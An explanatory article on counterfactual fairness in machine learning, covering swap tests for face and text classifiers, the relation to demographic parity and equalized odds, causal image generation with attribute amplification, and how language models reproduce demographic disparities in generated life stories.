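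The law can also prohibit the causal remedy. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars US employers from adjusting the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the two groups of job applicants differed in race, the employer could drop the 3-point deduction, but probably could not legally add 10 points to group 1's scores to achieve counterfactual fairness.

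## Does passing a swap test mean that groups get equal results?

In the invented job-applicant example, a rating could pass a swap test and still leave the two groups 12 points apart. The 2024 conference paper *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, by Jung, Yu and colleagues, looks for the same pattern in trained image classifiers. The researchers needed ordinary photographs to compare real men and women, and reliable edited copies of those photographs for the swap test.

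### Two sets of checked pairs

The original photographs were 720 test images from CelebA and 632 images from LFW, both collections of faces. InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, edited the photographs to turn each woman into a man or each man into a woman.

Most of the edits were rejected by five annotators, who compared each copy with its original on a list of features such as facial hair, jawline and brow ridge. The list also included make-up, because the editor tended to remove it along with feminine features and the researchers did not want to lose a pair for that reason alone. They kept a pair if at least three annotators accepted it, which left 230 pairs from CelebA (CelebA-CF) and 144 from LFW (LFW-CF). On CelebA they discarded 80% of the pairs that began with a man but only 57% of those that began with a woman, so most of the remaining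 CelebA pairs change a woman's face into a man's.

A second panel of five judged that sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in about 96% and 94%.

The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. The researchers counted how often a prediction changed between the original and the copy. On the full test sets of real photographs, they also measured each classifier's distance from equalized odds as the largest difference in prediction rates between men and women with the same true label. If a classifier recognised 90% of blond women and 43% of blond men, this disparity would be 47 points. The figures below are averages over four training runs.

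| Training | CelebA, changed predictions | CelebA, disparity | LFW, changed predictions | LFW, disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 47.10 | 18.06% | 7.66 |
| Augmentation | 4.65% | 44.71 | 12.15% | 7.86 |
| Pairing | 2.53% | 51.01 | 9.20% | 8.74 |

Pairing reduced the number of CelebA pairs with changed predictions from about 24 of 230 to about 6, but the disparity between real men and women rose on both collections. These increases are within the normal variation between runs (the standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA was 5.57 points), so it is safer to conclude only that pairing did not reduce the disparity.

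### Hair length

The editor changed beards and jawlines but was not supposed to change hair. In CelebA, most blond people are women, and women usually have longer hair. A classifier can therefore use either facial features or hair length to help predict whether someone is blond. Pairing penalises the use of facial features, and Jung and colleagues suggest that the classifier then relies more on hair length.

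They checked this by lengthening or shortening the hair in 160 photographs. The ordinary classifier changed its prediction for 15.3% of them, and the classifier trained with pairing changed its prediction for 20.4%.

They also proved a limit on how large the disparity can be. Let A be sex, Y the true label and Ŷ the prediction. Let h stand for the part of the picture that shows the true label, here the hair colour, and let g and g′ be two hair lengths. For a classifier that ignores the edited features,

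|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(h | y) max |P(Ŷ = y′ | h, g) − P(Ŷ = y′ | h, g′)|

where the sum runs over all values of h and the maximum over all pairs of hair lengths. In words, the disparity between men and women with the same label is at most the difference that hair length can make to the prediction, averaged over everything else that matters.

Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair 90% of the time when it is long and 50% of the time when it is short, so the limit on the disparity is 40 points. If 80% of blond women and 20% of blond men have long hair, the classifier recognises 82% of the women and 58% of the men, and the actual disparity is 24 points. It would reach 40 only if all the women had long hair and all the men had short hair.

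The proof assumes that, among people with the same label, h does not depend on hair length. This is doubtful for blond hair, because long hair shows more of its colour. For the same reason, shortening someone's hair complicates the test with edited hair, since it removes some of the evidence the classifier uses.

An artificial dataset avoids this difficulty. It consists of small pictures of objects, in which added graininess stands in for sex and altered contrast stands in for hair length. Pairing did worse on equalized odds as the two became more closely correlated. In the main version, the disparity was 27.5 points after ordinary training and 33.2 after pairing.

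In this explanation, "sex" means only visible features such as a beard. But growing up as a girl plausibly affects how long a person wears her hair. If "sex" includes that upbringing, the 2017 definition requires the hair to change too, and a classifier that relies on hair length is not counterfactually fair, even though it passed a swap test.

### Learning from an ordinary classifier

Jung and colleagues' remedy uses knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained teacher network. The teacher is an ordinary classifier, which responds to sex but relies less on hair length than a classifier trained with pairing does.

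Write f(x) for the list of numbers that the student computes for a photograph x, and f_T(x) for the teacher's list. For each photograph and its edited copy x′, the target is the teacher's average,

t = ½(f_T(x) + f_T(x′))

and the student's loss includes the penalty

½(‖f(x) − t‖² + ‖f(x′) − t‖²).

If the teacher gives a woman's photograph a "blond" score of 3 and the copy with a man's face a score of 1, the student's target for both is 2. Averaging removes the effect of the edit, and copying the teacher makes the student less likely to rely more on hair length instead. The full method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds this penalty to the ordinary loss and the pairing penalty.

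On CelebA, the disparity fell to 13.2 points, and 4.4% of predictions changed after an edit. On LFW, the disparity was 1.9 points, and 7.9% of predictions changed. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1% on CelebA and from 90.9% to 89.3% on LFW. Edits to hair length changed only 10.9% of the CelebA predictions. With a teacher that had itself been trained with pairing, the disparity on CelebA was 34.5 points instead of 13.2, which supports the hair-length explanation.

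The researchers also tried five methods that aim directly at equal treatment of groups and use no edited faces. The best one reduced the CelebA disparity to 19.0 points and the share of changed predictions to 4.6%, less than half its earlier level. On LFW, it reduced changed predictions only from 18.1% to 16.1%. The researchers describe the effect of such methods on swap tests as minimal, which fits the LFW result but not the CelebA one.

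### How the data came about

Earlier studies of tabular data had found that counterfactual fairness led to equal results for groups. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, worked out when counterfactual fairness does this and which measure of group fairness it satisfies.

A counterfactually fair predictor uses only the part of a person's record that the protected attribute does not affect. If that part is not associated with the attribute in the data, neither are the predictions, so demographic parity holds. If that part and the attribute are associated only through the true label, the association disappears among people with the same label, so equalized odds holds. If the unaffected part accounts for the whole association between group and label, calibration holds, meaning that the true label is equally common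 in every group among people with the same prediction.

Anthis and Veitch give an example of each.

| Source of bias in the data | Example | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Race affects whether police report a crime, but not who commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection by label | Illness and social status both affect who has a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection by other features | Race and finances both affect who borrows from a bank | Calibration |

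An example shows why selection by label breaks demographic parity. Suppose a district has 1,000 richer and 1,000 poorer people, and half of each group has a disease. In both groups, a lab test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. All the richer people take the test. Among the poorer people, all 500 who are ill take it, but only 100 of the 500 who are healthy do. In the lab's data, the test is positive for 50% of the richer people and 77% of the poorer ones. The error rates are still equal across the groups, so equalized odds holds.

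To test the theory, Anthis and Veitch took US census data on income, divided people into two invented groups, and made group membership affect each person's recorded race. They then introduced each kind of bias in turn and built a predictor that was counterfactually fair according to their theory. The table shows how much the groups differed on each measure.

| Bias introduced | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
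|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
| Selection by label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by other features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each case the predictor came very close to satisfying the matching measure but did not satisfy the other two. Fairness did not always reduce accuracy. With selection by label, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%).

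The experiment confirms the mathematics, but the researchers had built each dataset to fit its graph. With real data, someone has to find out how people entered the dataset and got their labels. The theory also assumes that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute or confounds it. Hair length violates this assumption in the face photographs, and region violates it for the job applicants.

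### Does the text cause the label?

For text, the right group measure also depends on whether the label came before or after the writing. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) compares two tasks. Readers read a product review and then vote on whether it is helpful, so the text causes the label. A film's star rating expresses an opinion the reviewer already holds while writing, so the label causes the text.

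Suppose an attribute of the text is associated with the label but should not affect the prediction. If the label causes the text, a predictor that ignores the attribute will still give different predictions on average across values of the attribute, because the labels differ. Among texts with the same label, its predictions should not depend on the attribute, which is equalized odds. If the text causes the label and an unobserved common cause links the attribute with the label, the part of the text that the attribute does not affect is independent of the attribute, so the predictions should satisfy demographic parity.

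This lets developers train for invariance without writing swapped texts. They need only each text's attribute and a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss. One version of the penalty compares the distribution of all predictions between the two values of the attribute, which pushes the model towards demographic parity. The other compares the distributions separately for each label, which pushes the model towards equalized odds.

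Veitch and colleagues tried both penalties with BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. In one experiment, they attached meaningless markers to the words "the" and "a" so that the markers were associated with the review's score. The score comes before the text here, so equalized odds should be the better target. Changing the markers altered 1.4% of predictions when the model was trained with the equalized-odds penalty. The best model trained with the other penalty changed 2.8% of its predictions and also lost accuracy.

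In another experiment, the attribute was whether a review was positive or negative, and the researchers tested the classifiers by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The matching penalty again made predictions more stable. When the task was to predict the product type, which is determined before the review is written, the demographic parity penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

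None of these attributes was protected, but the same reasoning applies to those that are. Raters judge a comment's toxicity after reading it, whereas a person has an occupation before anyone writes their biography. A developer who used the same penalty for both tasks would therefore probably choose wrongly for one of them. Even the right penalty does not guarantee invariance, because it compares groups of texts and does not measure how the prediction for one text would have changed if the attribute had been different.

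### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter defend their claim that counterfactual fairness is practically equivalent to demographic parity in two steps.

They start with a counterfactually fair predictor that relies on background factors. In their view, these factors must be independent of the protected attribute, since otherwise a person's merit would depend on their race or sex. The predictions are then independent of the attribute too, which is demographic parity. Silva accepts this for the special case in which the independence assumption holds. The assumption fails when a predictor uses a confounder, such as age in the example of the two ethnic groups.

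Rosenblatt and Witter also argue in the other direction, from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. They start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, treat its output as a background factor, u, and define a new predictor that returns u. Changing the protected attribute while holding u fixed cannot change the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They acknowledge that they are choosing a causal model to suit the predictor.

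Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. The structural equations are supposed to describe how the world produced a person's record, so an analyst cannot choose them to suit a predictor.

His counterexample is a standardised score. Suppose exam scores X follow a bell curve in each group, with a mean of 50 in group 0 and 40 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. The predictor measures how far each person is from the average of their own group:

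Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

Here μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation for the person's group. Ŷ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly.

A person in group 0 who scored 60 has a prediction of 1. To tell whether the predictor is counterfactually fair, we need to know what this person would have scored in group 1. That depends on the correlation ρ between the scores the same people would get in group 0 and in group 1. The expected score in group 1 is 40 + 10ρ, so the expected prediction is ρ, with a variance of 1 − ρ².

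| Correlation ρ | Expected score in group 1 | Expected prediction | Standard deviation of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is certain to stay the same only if the correlation is 1, in which case everyone would keep their rank if they changed groups. If the correlation is 0, the skills that help people in one group don't predict how they would do in the other. As in the coin-toss example, no data can show which correlation is correct.

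Silva seems to have the stronger argument. Many examples in the field, including the equation for Bob's income, use a single background factor that carries over unchanged from one group to the other. This builds in a correlation of 1 and can make demographic parity look sufficient when the result depends on that causal assumption.

Anthis and Veitch's equivalences don't cover the counterexample because they assume faithfulness, which means that causal effects never cancel exactly. In the standardised score, subtracting the group's mean cancels the effect of group on the exam. A developer who trains a model to satisfy demographic parity may well produce such a cancellation on purpose. A group measure is therefore more reliable for showing that a predictor is not counterfactually fair, given the right causal graph, than for showing that it is.

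### Gender in biographies and comments

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) presents the most direct comparison for text. In one task, a classifier predicted people's occupations from their online biographies. Using the original biographies, the researchers measured how much more often the classifier correctly identified women than men in each occupation. They then repeated the measurement on counterfactual pairs, which are versions of the same biography that differ only in gendered words such as "she" and "he".

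The gap between real women and men can be in the opposite direction to the gap on swapped biographies. A simple word-count classifier recognised female physicians 10.5 percentage points more often than male physicians, yet female words in a physician's biography made it 0.5 points less likely to get the occupation right. Setting the weights of all gendered words to zero removed the gap on swapped biographies, but a gap between real women and men remained for most occupations, evidently because the rest of a biography also differs by gender.

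The other task was toxicity detection in comments that mention women or men. The gap for this task is the difference between the shares of comments the classifier flags for each gender, and it is negative if comments about men are flagged more often. The table gives results for BERT in percentage points. For biographies, each figure is a type of average of the gap's size across all occupations. Reweighting gives rare combinations of gender and label more weight in training, and undersampling removes examples of common combinations.

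| Training | Biographies, real people | Biographies, swapped words | Comments, real | Comments, swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.47 | 1.46 | −2.79 | 0.89 |
| Augmentation | 6.49 | 0.14 | −3.02 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting | 4.63 | 0.38 | −1.44 | 1.44 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | 4.67 | 0.13 | −1.90 | 0.11 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 4.60 | 0.15 | −1.76 | 0.33 |

Adding swapped copies to the training data removed nine tenths of the gap on swapped biographies but hardly changed the gap between real women and men. Reweighting reduced both gaps for biographies. For comments, reweighting reduced the gap between groups in real comments but made the classifier more sensitive to swapped words.

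Combining augmentation and reweighting worked better than augmentation alone on real people and comments, and better than reweighting alone on swapped words. Accuracy on biographies stayed close to the 95.6% reached with ordinary training, at 95.8% with reweighting and augmentation and 95.1% with undersampling. But the classifier still recognised women and men in the same occupation at rates that differed by about 4.6 percentage points, which was most of the original gap.

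The right target gap for the comments is less obvious. In the training data, raters marked 10.0% of the comments about women as toxic and 12.1% of those about men, so a classifier that agreed with every rating would have a gap of about −2.1. Both combined methods came closer to this figure than ordinary training did. Reducing the gap to zero would make sense only if the raters had been too hard on comments about men or too lenient with comments about women.

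## Can an image model represent how attributes affect one another?

Turning a man's face into a woman's should remove his moustache, but drawing a moustache on a woman should not turn her into a man. An image editor that has learned only which attributes occur together, like the one Denton and colleagues used, has no basis for treating these two edits differently. Since 2020, researchers have tried to supply that basis with a causal graph. A program uses the graph to determine which other attributes should change, and the image generator then draws the result.

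### One face, step by step

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) proposed an early method of this kind in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. In one of their graphs, age affects whether a person has grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses, and these attributes affect the picture. For a photograph x of a young woman with dark hair and glasses, whose list of attributes is a, the method follows the same three steps as the calculation of Bob's income.

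Abduction now has two parts. The first uses an encoder E to compute z = E(x, a), a list of numbers meant to capture everything the attributes leave unexplained, such as the woman's pose, the shape of her nose and the background. The second infers a separate background factor for each attribute. Suppose 20% of young people and 40% of older people wear glasses. The model can represent this with a random number u between 0 and 1. Young people wear glasses if u is below 0.2, and older people do if it is below 0.4. The woman is young and wears glasses, so her u is below 0.2.

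Action changes "young" to "not young". Prediction then updates the attributes that age affects. Her u is also below 0.4, so she keeps her glasses. If 2% of young people and 30% of older people have grey hair, the same reasoning turns her hair grey with a probability of 0.28/0.98, or about 29%. Finally, the generator G draws the new picture from the old remainder and the new attributes a′:

x′ = G(z, a′)

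Another equation, in which older people wear glasses when u is above 0.6, would fit the same percentages, but under it the woman would lose her glasses as she aged. As in the coin-toss example, photographs of different people cannot show which equation is right. Dash and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the data determine the equations once the graph is known.

### Pale skin and attractiveness

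An earlier method, DeepSCM, generated images with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Dash and colleagues instead used a GAN whose discriminator sees each image together with its code and attributes. They compared the two methods on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are more intense. Their method had a larger median error than DeepSCM for thickness (0.408 against 0.253) and a smaller one for intensity (10.7 against 12.5).

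On CelebA, DeepSCM only partly changed hair and skin colour and failed to add a fringe, while the new method did both. The researchers made this comparison by eye, and they themselves had to adapt DeepSCM to face images. They also showed people ten pairs of faces and asked which face in each pair had been edited. The average score over 66 responses was 5.15 out of 10, close to the 5 expected from guessing. But the unedited faces had also been through the generator, so the edited ones might still not pass for real photographs.

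The researchers then tested a classifier that predicts CelebA's "attractive" label. They compared its prediction for each redrawn face with its prediction for the same face redrawn with an attribute changed. Both pictures contain traces of redrawing, which provides the control that Cheong and colleagues' study of facial expressions lacked. The bias score is the share of faces that switch to "attractive" minus the share that switch away from it, and Dash and colleagues treat scores within 0.05 of zero as insignificant.

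| Change | Verdicts changed | Of these, to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair, pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair, pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair, pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Pale skin raised the score by 0.09 to 0.14, depending on hair colour. The researchers report no bias related to wearing a necklace.

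The paper's proof that a classifier with a score of zero is counterfactually fair also seems mistaken. The 2017 definition requires each person's prediction to stay the same, and a score based on averages cannot show that. Brightening the picture changed more predictions than anything else in the table, yet its score is almost zero because the changes in the two directions cancel out.

To reduce the bias, Dash and colleagues trained the classifier further with a version of logit pairing that penalises the squared difference between its outputs for the two redrawn faces. The bias for pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032 with black hair, from 0.077 to −0.041 with blond hair and from 0.154 to 0.012 with brown hair. The starting values differ slightly from those in the table. Accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%.

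None of these results needed a causal graph, because in the graph for hair and skin no attribute affects any other, so changing one is just an attribute swap. The graph for age did change the pictures. Making young faces older and updating the hair, hairline and glasses gave a bias score of −0.136. Making older faces younger gave 0.087. The test was not repeated with hair and glasses held fixed, so it is unclear how much of this bias a simple swap would have missed.

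They left out sex. Any graph that included it would also have to include social conventions, and they call an earlier graph, in which gender affects smiling, "problematic".

### Two codes instead of one

Kim and colleagues were less cautious about sex and listed smiling among the things it affects. Their main concern was the remainder z. If a single code stores everything about a person, it may also store effects of the attribute, which then stay in the picture after the attribute changes. Removing everything correlated with the attribute would also remove some things that should stay.

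They therefore used two codes, one for features the attribute affects and one for the rest. During training, another network learns to distinguish real combinations of the attribute and the two codes from shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. This makes the first code independent of both the attribute and the second code, but the second code may still be correlated with the attribute.

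Most people with moustaches in CelebA are men, and an older method with one code turned women into men when it added a moustache. The method with two codes kept them as women. According to a classifier, the person's sex matched the redrawn original in 93.9% of the two-code method's pictures, compared with 89.0% for the best of the three rival autoencoders. However, the classifier detected the intended change to the moustache only about half the time, so some faces may have kept their other attributes because the edit did very little.

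Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Later generators draw much sharper pictures, but better pictures brought a new problem.

### Attribute amplification

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) applied the design to chest X-rays. The graph contains age, sex, race and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Age affects the disease, and all four affect the image. The generated images sometimes did not reflect the requested attributes, so the researchers trained the generator further. This training rewarded the generator when a set of fixed classifiers detected those attributes in the new image.

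In 2024, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* that this extra training also exaggerated attributes that were meant to stay the same. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.65. If the researchers change only the patient's race, the label is still "disease", so training pushes the probability towards 1, and the new image shows a sicker patient. Race now affects the disease in the generated images, although it has no such effect in the assumed graph.

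Their repair keeps the definite label as the target for attributes that the intervention changes, directly or through the graph. For all other attributes, the target is the classifier's output on the original image, 0.65 in this example.

The table shows how well classifiers recognised attributes that should have stayed the same, measured as AUC in percent. A value above the one for real images is a sign of exaggeration.

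| Attribute changed | Attribute measured | Real images | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Disease | 94.2 | 96.4 | 94.3 |
| Sex | Race | 93.8 | 97.1 | 93.3 |
| Sex | Disease | 94.2 | 97.8 | 94.5 |
| Disease | Race | 93.8 | 97.3 | 93.8 |

An auditor who used the unrepaired images to test the effect of changing a patient's sex might attribute a new diagnosis to sex when the exaggerated disease caused it.

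The repaired images were still not equivalent to real ones. Xia and colleagues trained new classifiers only on images with the sex changed and tested them on real X-rays. The AUC for predicting disease was 94.0, almost as high as after training on real images, but the AUC for predicting sex was 90.0 instead of 99.6.

### Diffusion models

The same fault reappeared in diffusion models for a different reason. These models can run their denoising steps backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would have produced it under the original attributes. This noise serves as the remainder, and the model denoises it again with the new attributes. The change is often too faint, so developers strengthen it with a technique called guidance. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once without any attributes (e₀) and once with all of them (e), and uses

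e₀ + w(e − e₀).

A weight w above 1 exaggerates the effect of the attributes. But e depends on all of them, so raising w to strengthen a smile also strengthens every other attribute in the list.

Three of the researchers behind the 2024 repair worked on this version of the problem too. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, use the causal graph to divide the attributes into those the intervention affects and those it does not. The model makes a separate estimate for each group, e₁ and e₂, and combines them with separate weights:

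e₀ + w₁(e₁ − e₀) + w₂(e₂ − e₀)

They tested this on celebrity faces with three attributes and assumed that the attributes do not affect one another. The table shows the AUC in percent for each attribute after an edit to smiling.

| Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 1) | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 |
| One weight of 3 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 |
| Weights of 3 and 1.2 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 |

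With a single weight, an edit meant only to add a smile also made one person look older and added glasses. Separate weights made the smile at least as clear and left the other attributes nearly unchanged. But separate weights can also overcorrect. When the edit changed age with the same weights, the AUC for sex fell from 95.7 to 90.0, so signs of sex had become fainter.

Changing the sex attribute in chest X-rays raised the AUC of the other attributes by an average of 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and 0.6 points with separate weights. In the same comparison, the 2024 repair raised it by 5.7 points, far more than in the original study. The two studies used different classifiers, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

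This is probably the best-supported repair so far. It requires no retraining if the model already accepts separate attributes, but somebody must supply the graph. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) similarly attaches a given graph to an existing text-to-image model. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose a graph for each picture. In one of its examples, changing gender also changes facial hair and is supposed to leave everything else alone. The edits followed these graphs more closely than edits made with older techniques, but that cannot show that the graphs were right.

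### Is it still the same person?

Even with the right causal graph, it is hard to know whether the rest of the picture is what it would have been if the attribute had been different. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) store a summary of the picture's content in addition to the noise, to help preserve the person's identity. They describe a trade-off between preserving identity and making the change the causal model implies.

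*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains why the remainder is a problem in principle. An attribute such as brain volume is a single number. If a larger background factor always means a larger volume, and the other assumptions about the graph hold, the data determine the counterfactual. But the remainder of a picture consists of thousands of numbers, for which "larger" has no obvious meaning. In practice, researchers use whatever the generator returns when they run it backwards.

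*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the condition to many dimensions, but developers can only build it into a model during training. The resulting X-rays scored better than earlier ones on standard tests, but according to the paper, "this alone does not imply causal validity".

Vishnubhatla and colleagues prove a result that supports this caution. If two methods both deliver the requested attributes exactly, any test that only reads attributes off the new pictures must give them the same score, however much the pictures differ otherwise. A more informative check is to request no change, which should return the original photograph. Their own method passes by design. It skips the noise and moves the photograph directly, according to the difference between the model's outputs for the old and new attributes, which is zero when the attributes are the same.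 But passing this check doesn't show how the picture should look when an attribute changes.

### Causes outside the picture

All these graphs contain only a few recorded attributes, most of them visible in the image. CelebA's labels include hair colour and glasses, but not schooling or income. A developer could draw an arrow from sex to income, but could not estimate the effect without income data, and a change in income would give the generator little to show in the image. A causal image model can therefore represent how ageing turns hair grey, but not how a better school would have changed Jamal's grades.

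The X-ray graph has a similar gap because it treats race and disease as independent. Even if poverty made one group more likely to fall ill, changing a patient's race in the graph would leave the disease unchanged. A diagnostic classifier could therefore pass the test while one group was ill more often than the other.

The graphs also have no variable for how people were selected for the dataset. In the celebrity photographs that Xia and colleagues used, the labels "Male" and "Young" have a correlation of −0.33, so the men tend to be older than the women. They attribute this to how the data was collected and treat the two labels as independent. That makes sense for editing a face, because changing a person's sex would not change their age. But a classifier trained on the same photographs still learns from data in which the men tend to be older.

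## How can the causes of a disparity in generated text be measured and removed?

A written life story can state a person's schooling and income, while a portrait can show little of either. If someone asks a language model for a story about a 24-year-old white woman that mentions her education, her income and whether she smokes marijuana, the model has to make up all three. Researchers can treat thousands of such stories as a survey of an imaginary population and look for the causes of its disparities much as they would with real data.

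### A model that supplies its own causes

In the job-applicant example, the model computed only the rating. The test scores and home regions came from the world, as did any problems in the applicants' schools. Plečko points out that a generative model also produces the earlier variables. When it writes about a woman, it fills in her education and then what someone with that education earns. It therefore has its own version of every equation in the causal model, including the one for how group membership affects schooling.

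These versions can be far from the real ones. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with ten large US datasets. For example, the researchers asked whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana, and compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the survey's figures. A score of 0 meant that the model did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant that its probabilities were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures. The best model averaged 22 on questions about one personal characteristic and 17 on questions that combined several. When the researchers asked the models to state the probability, the best averages were 41 and 33. On a selection of the harder questions, giving the national average for everybody would have scored 46. Newer models may do better, but an analyst cannot assume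 that a model's imaginary population resembles the real one.

### Replacing the world's mechanisms in stages

The averages used to split a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects combine three factors, one each for the outcome, the mediators and the confounders. Plečko gives each factor a switch:

Σ E_s(Y | a, m, z) P_t(m | b, z) P_r(z | g)

Each of s, t and r can be set to "world" or "model". With all three set to "world", the formula describes the real survey. The analyst then changes them to "model" one after another.

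At the first stage, the language model receives a real person's race, sex, age, education and income, and generates only the outcome, such as marijuana use. At the second stage, it receives race, sex and age, and generates education, income and the outcome. At the third, it generates all of these variables. This order is convenient because the analyst can take the earlier variables from real records and have the model generate the rest. Applying real-world mechanisms to generated people would be harder, because the analyst would first have to estimate from the survey how education and income jointly depend on the variables before them.

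The analyst computes the three effects at every stage. The difference between the real disparity and the model's disparity is then the sum of nine changes, one for each effect at each stage. For an ordinary predictor, six of the nine are zero, because it replaces only the outcome.

### From stories to data

The model is prompted to write a single story of under 200 words about an adult living in the United States in 2023. The prompt lists the known facts, such as the person being white, female and aged 30 to 34, and each unknown fact with its possible values. One reply described Sarah, who had a bachelor's degree and an income of $50,000 to $74,999 and had used marijuana in the past month.

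A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then reads the story and answers a multiple-choice question about each unknown fact. To check the model's answers, a person read 140 story-fact pairs. The story left the answer unclear in 4.9% of the pairs, and the person and the model agreed on 96.4% of the rest.

Plečko describes the results as the model's "beliefs" about the world, but the text a model generates can differ from its answers to direct questions. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe a group's range of opinions more accurately than they simulate it. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had three models predict how people in 66 countries and regions would answer a survey. For 37% of the questions, the answer to which a model assigned the highest percentage was not the one it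 was most likely to give when answering directly. Story frequencies are therefore evidence about the stories a model writes, which are the right thing to measure for a developer who uses the model to generate synthetic people.

### What ten models wrote

Plečko tested ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The real data came from three US surveys from 2023. Plečko drew 8,192 people from each survey, using its weights to make the sample nationally representative, and used the same people for every model.

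The table shows the effects in the real surveys, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. "Minority" here means Black or Hispanic, and a positive figure means the outcome is more common among minority people or women.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | Minority and white | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | Minority and white | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
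| Income below $50,000 | Women and men | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

Measuring three effects at three stages in three surveys gives 27 effects for each model. Plečko counts an effect as amplified if the model's version has the same sign and is larger, dampened if it has the same sign but is smaller, and reversed if the sign changes. Depending on the model, 15 to 44% of the effects were amplified, 30 to 59% dampened and 7 to 44% reversed. A model's size and developer poorly predicted how it changed the effects. Qwen 3.5 27B reversed 44% of them and Qwen 3.5 9B only 7%, and models from the same family were on average no more alike than models from different families.

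These shares evidently include the two effects that favour minority people, although the paper says they cover only effects that put the protected group at a disadvantage. Only seven of the nine real effects do that, which would leave 21 effects per model, and no whole number out of 21 rounds to 15%. All the percentages fit counts out of 27.

The shares are also hard to interpret, and less informative than the individual cases, because the labels don't account for statistical uncertainty. A model that reproduced the real effects perfectly would still be labeled as amplifying about half of them and dampening the other half, because of sampling noise. Three of the nine real effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a change of sign in those means little.

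| Supplied by the model | Gemma 3 27B: direct effect on marijuana use | Qwen 3.5 27B: indirect effect on diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (real survey) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | 3.2 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome and mediators | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.1 ± 1.8 |
| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |

In the real survey, minority people were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana than white people of the same age, sex, education and income. In Gemma's stories, they were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use it when the model also supplied education and income.

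A direct effect can change sign when the mediators change, even though by definition it does not run through them, because it is an average over people with different mediators. Suppose that in a model's stories, minority characters are 5 percentage points less likely than white characters to use marijuana among graduates, but 10 points more likely among non-graduates. The direct effect averages these two differences, weighted by the shares of graduates and non-graduates in the white group. If 80% of that group are graduates, the direct effect is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2 points. If the model makes only 40% of them graduates, it is 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 10 = 4 points.

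In a swapped-prompt audit, a prompt that states the person's education and income corresponds to the first stage, where Gemma's direct effect was not clearly different from zero. An auditor who used only such prompts could miss a stereotype that appears when the model fills in the details of a person's life itself.

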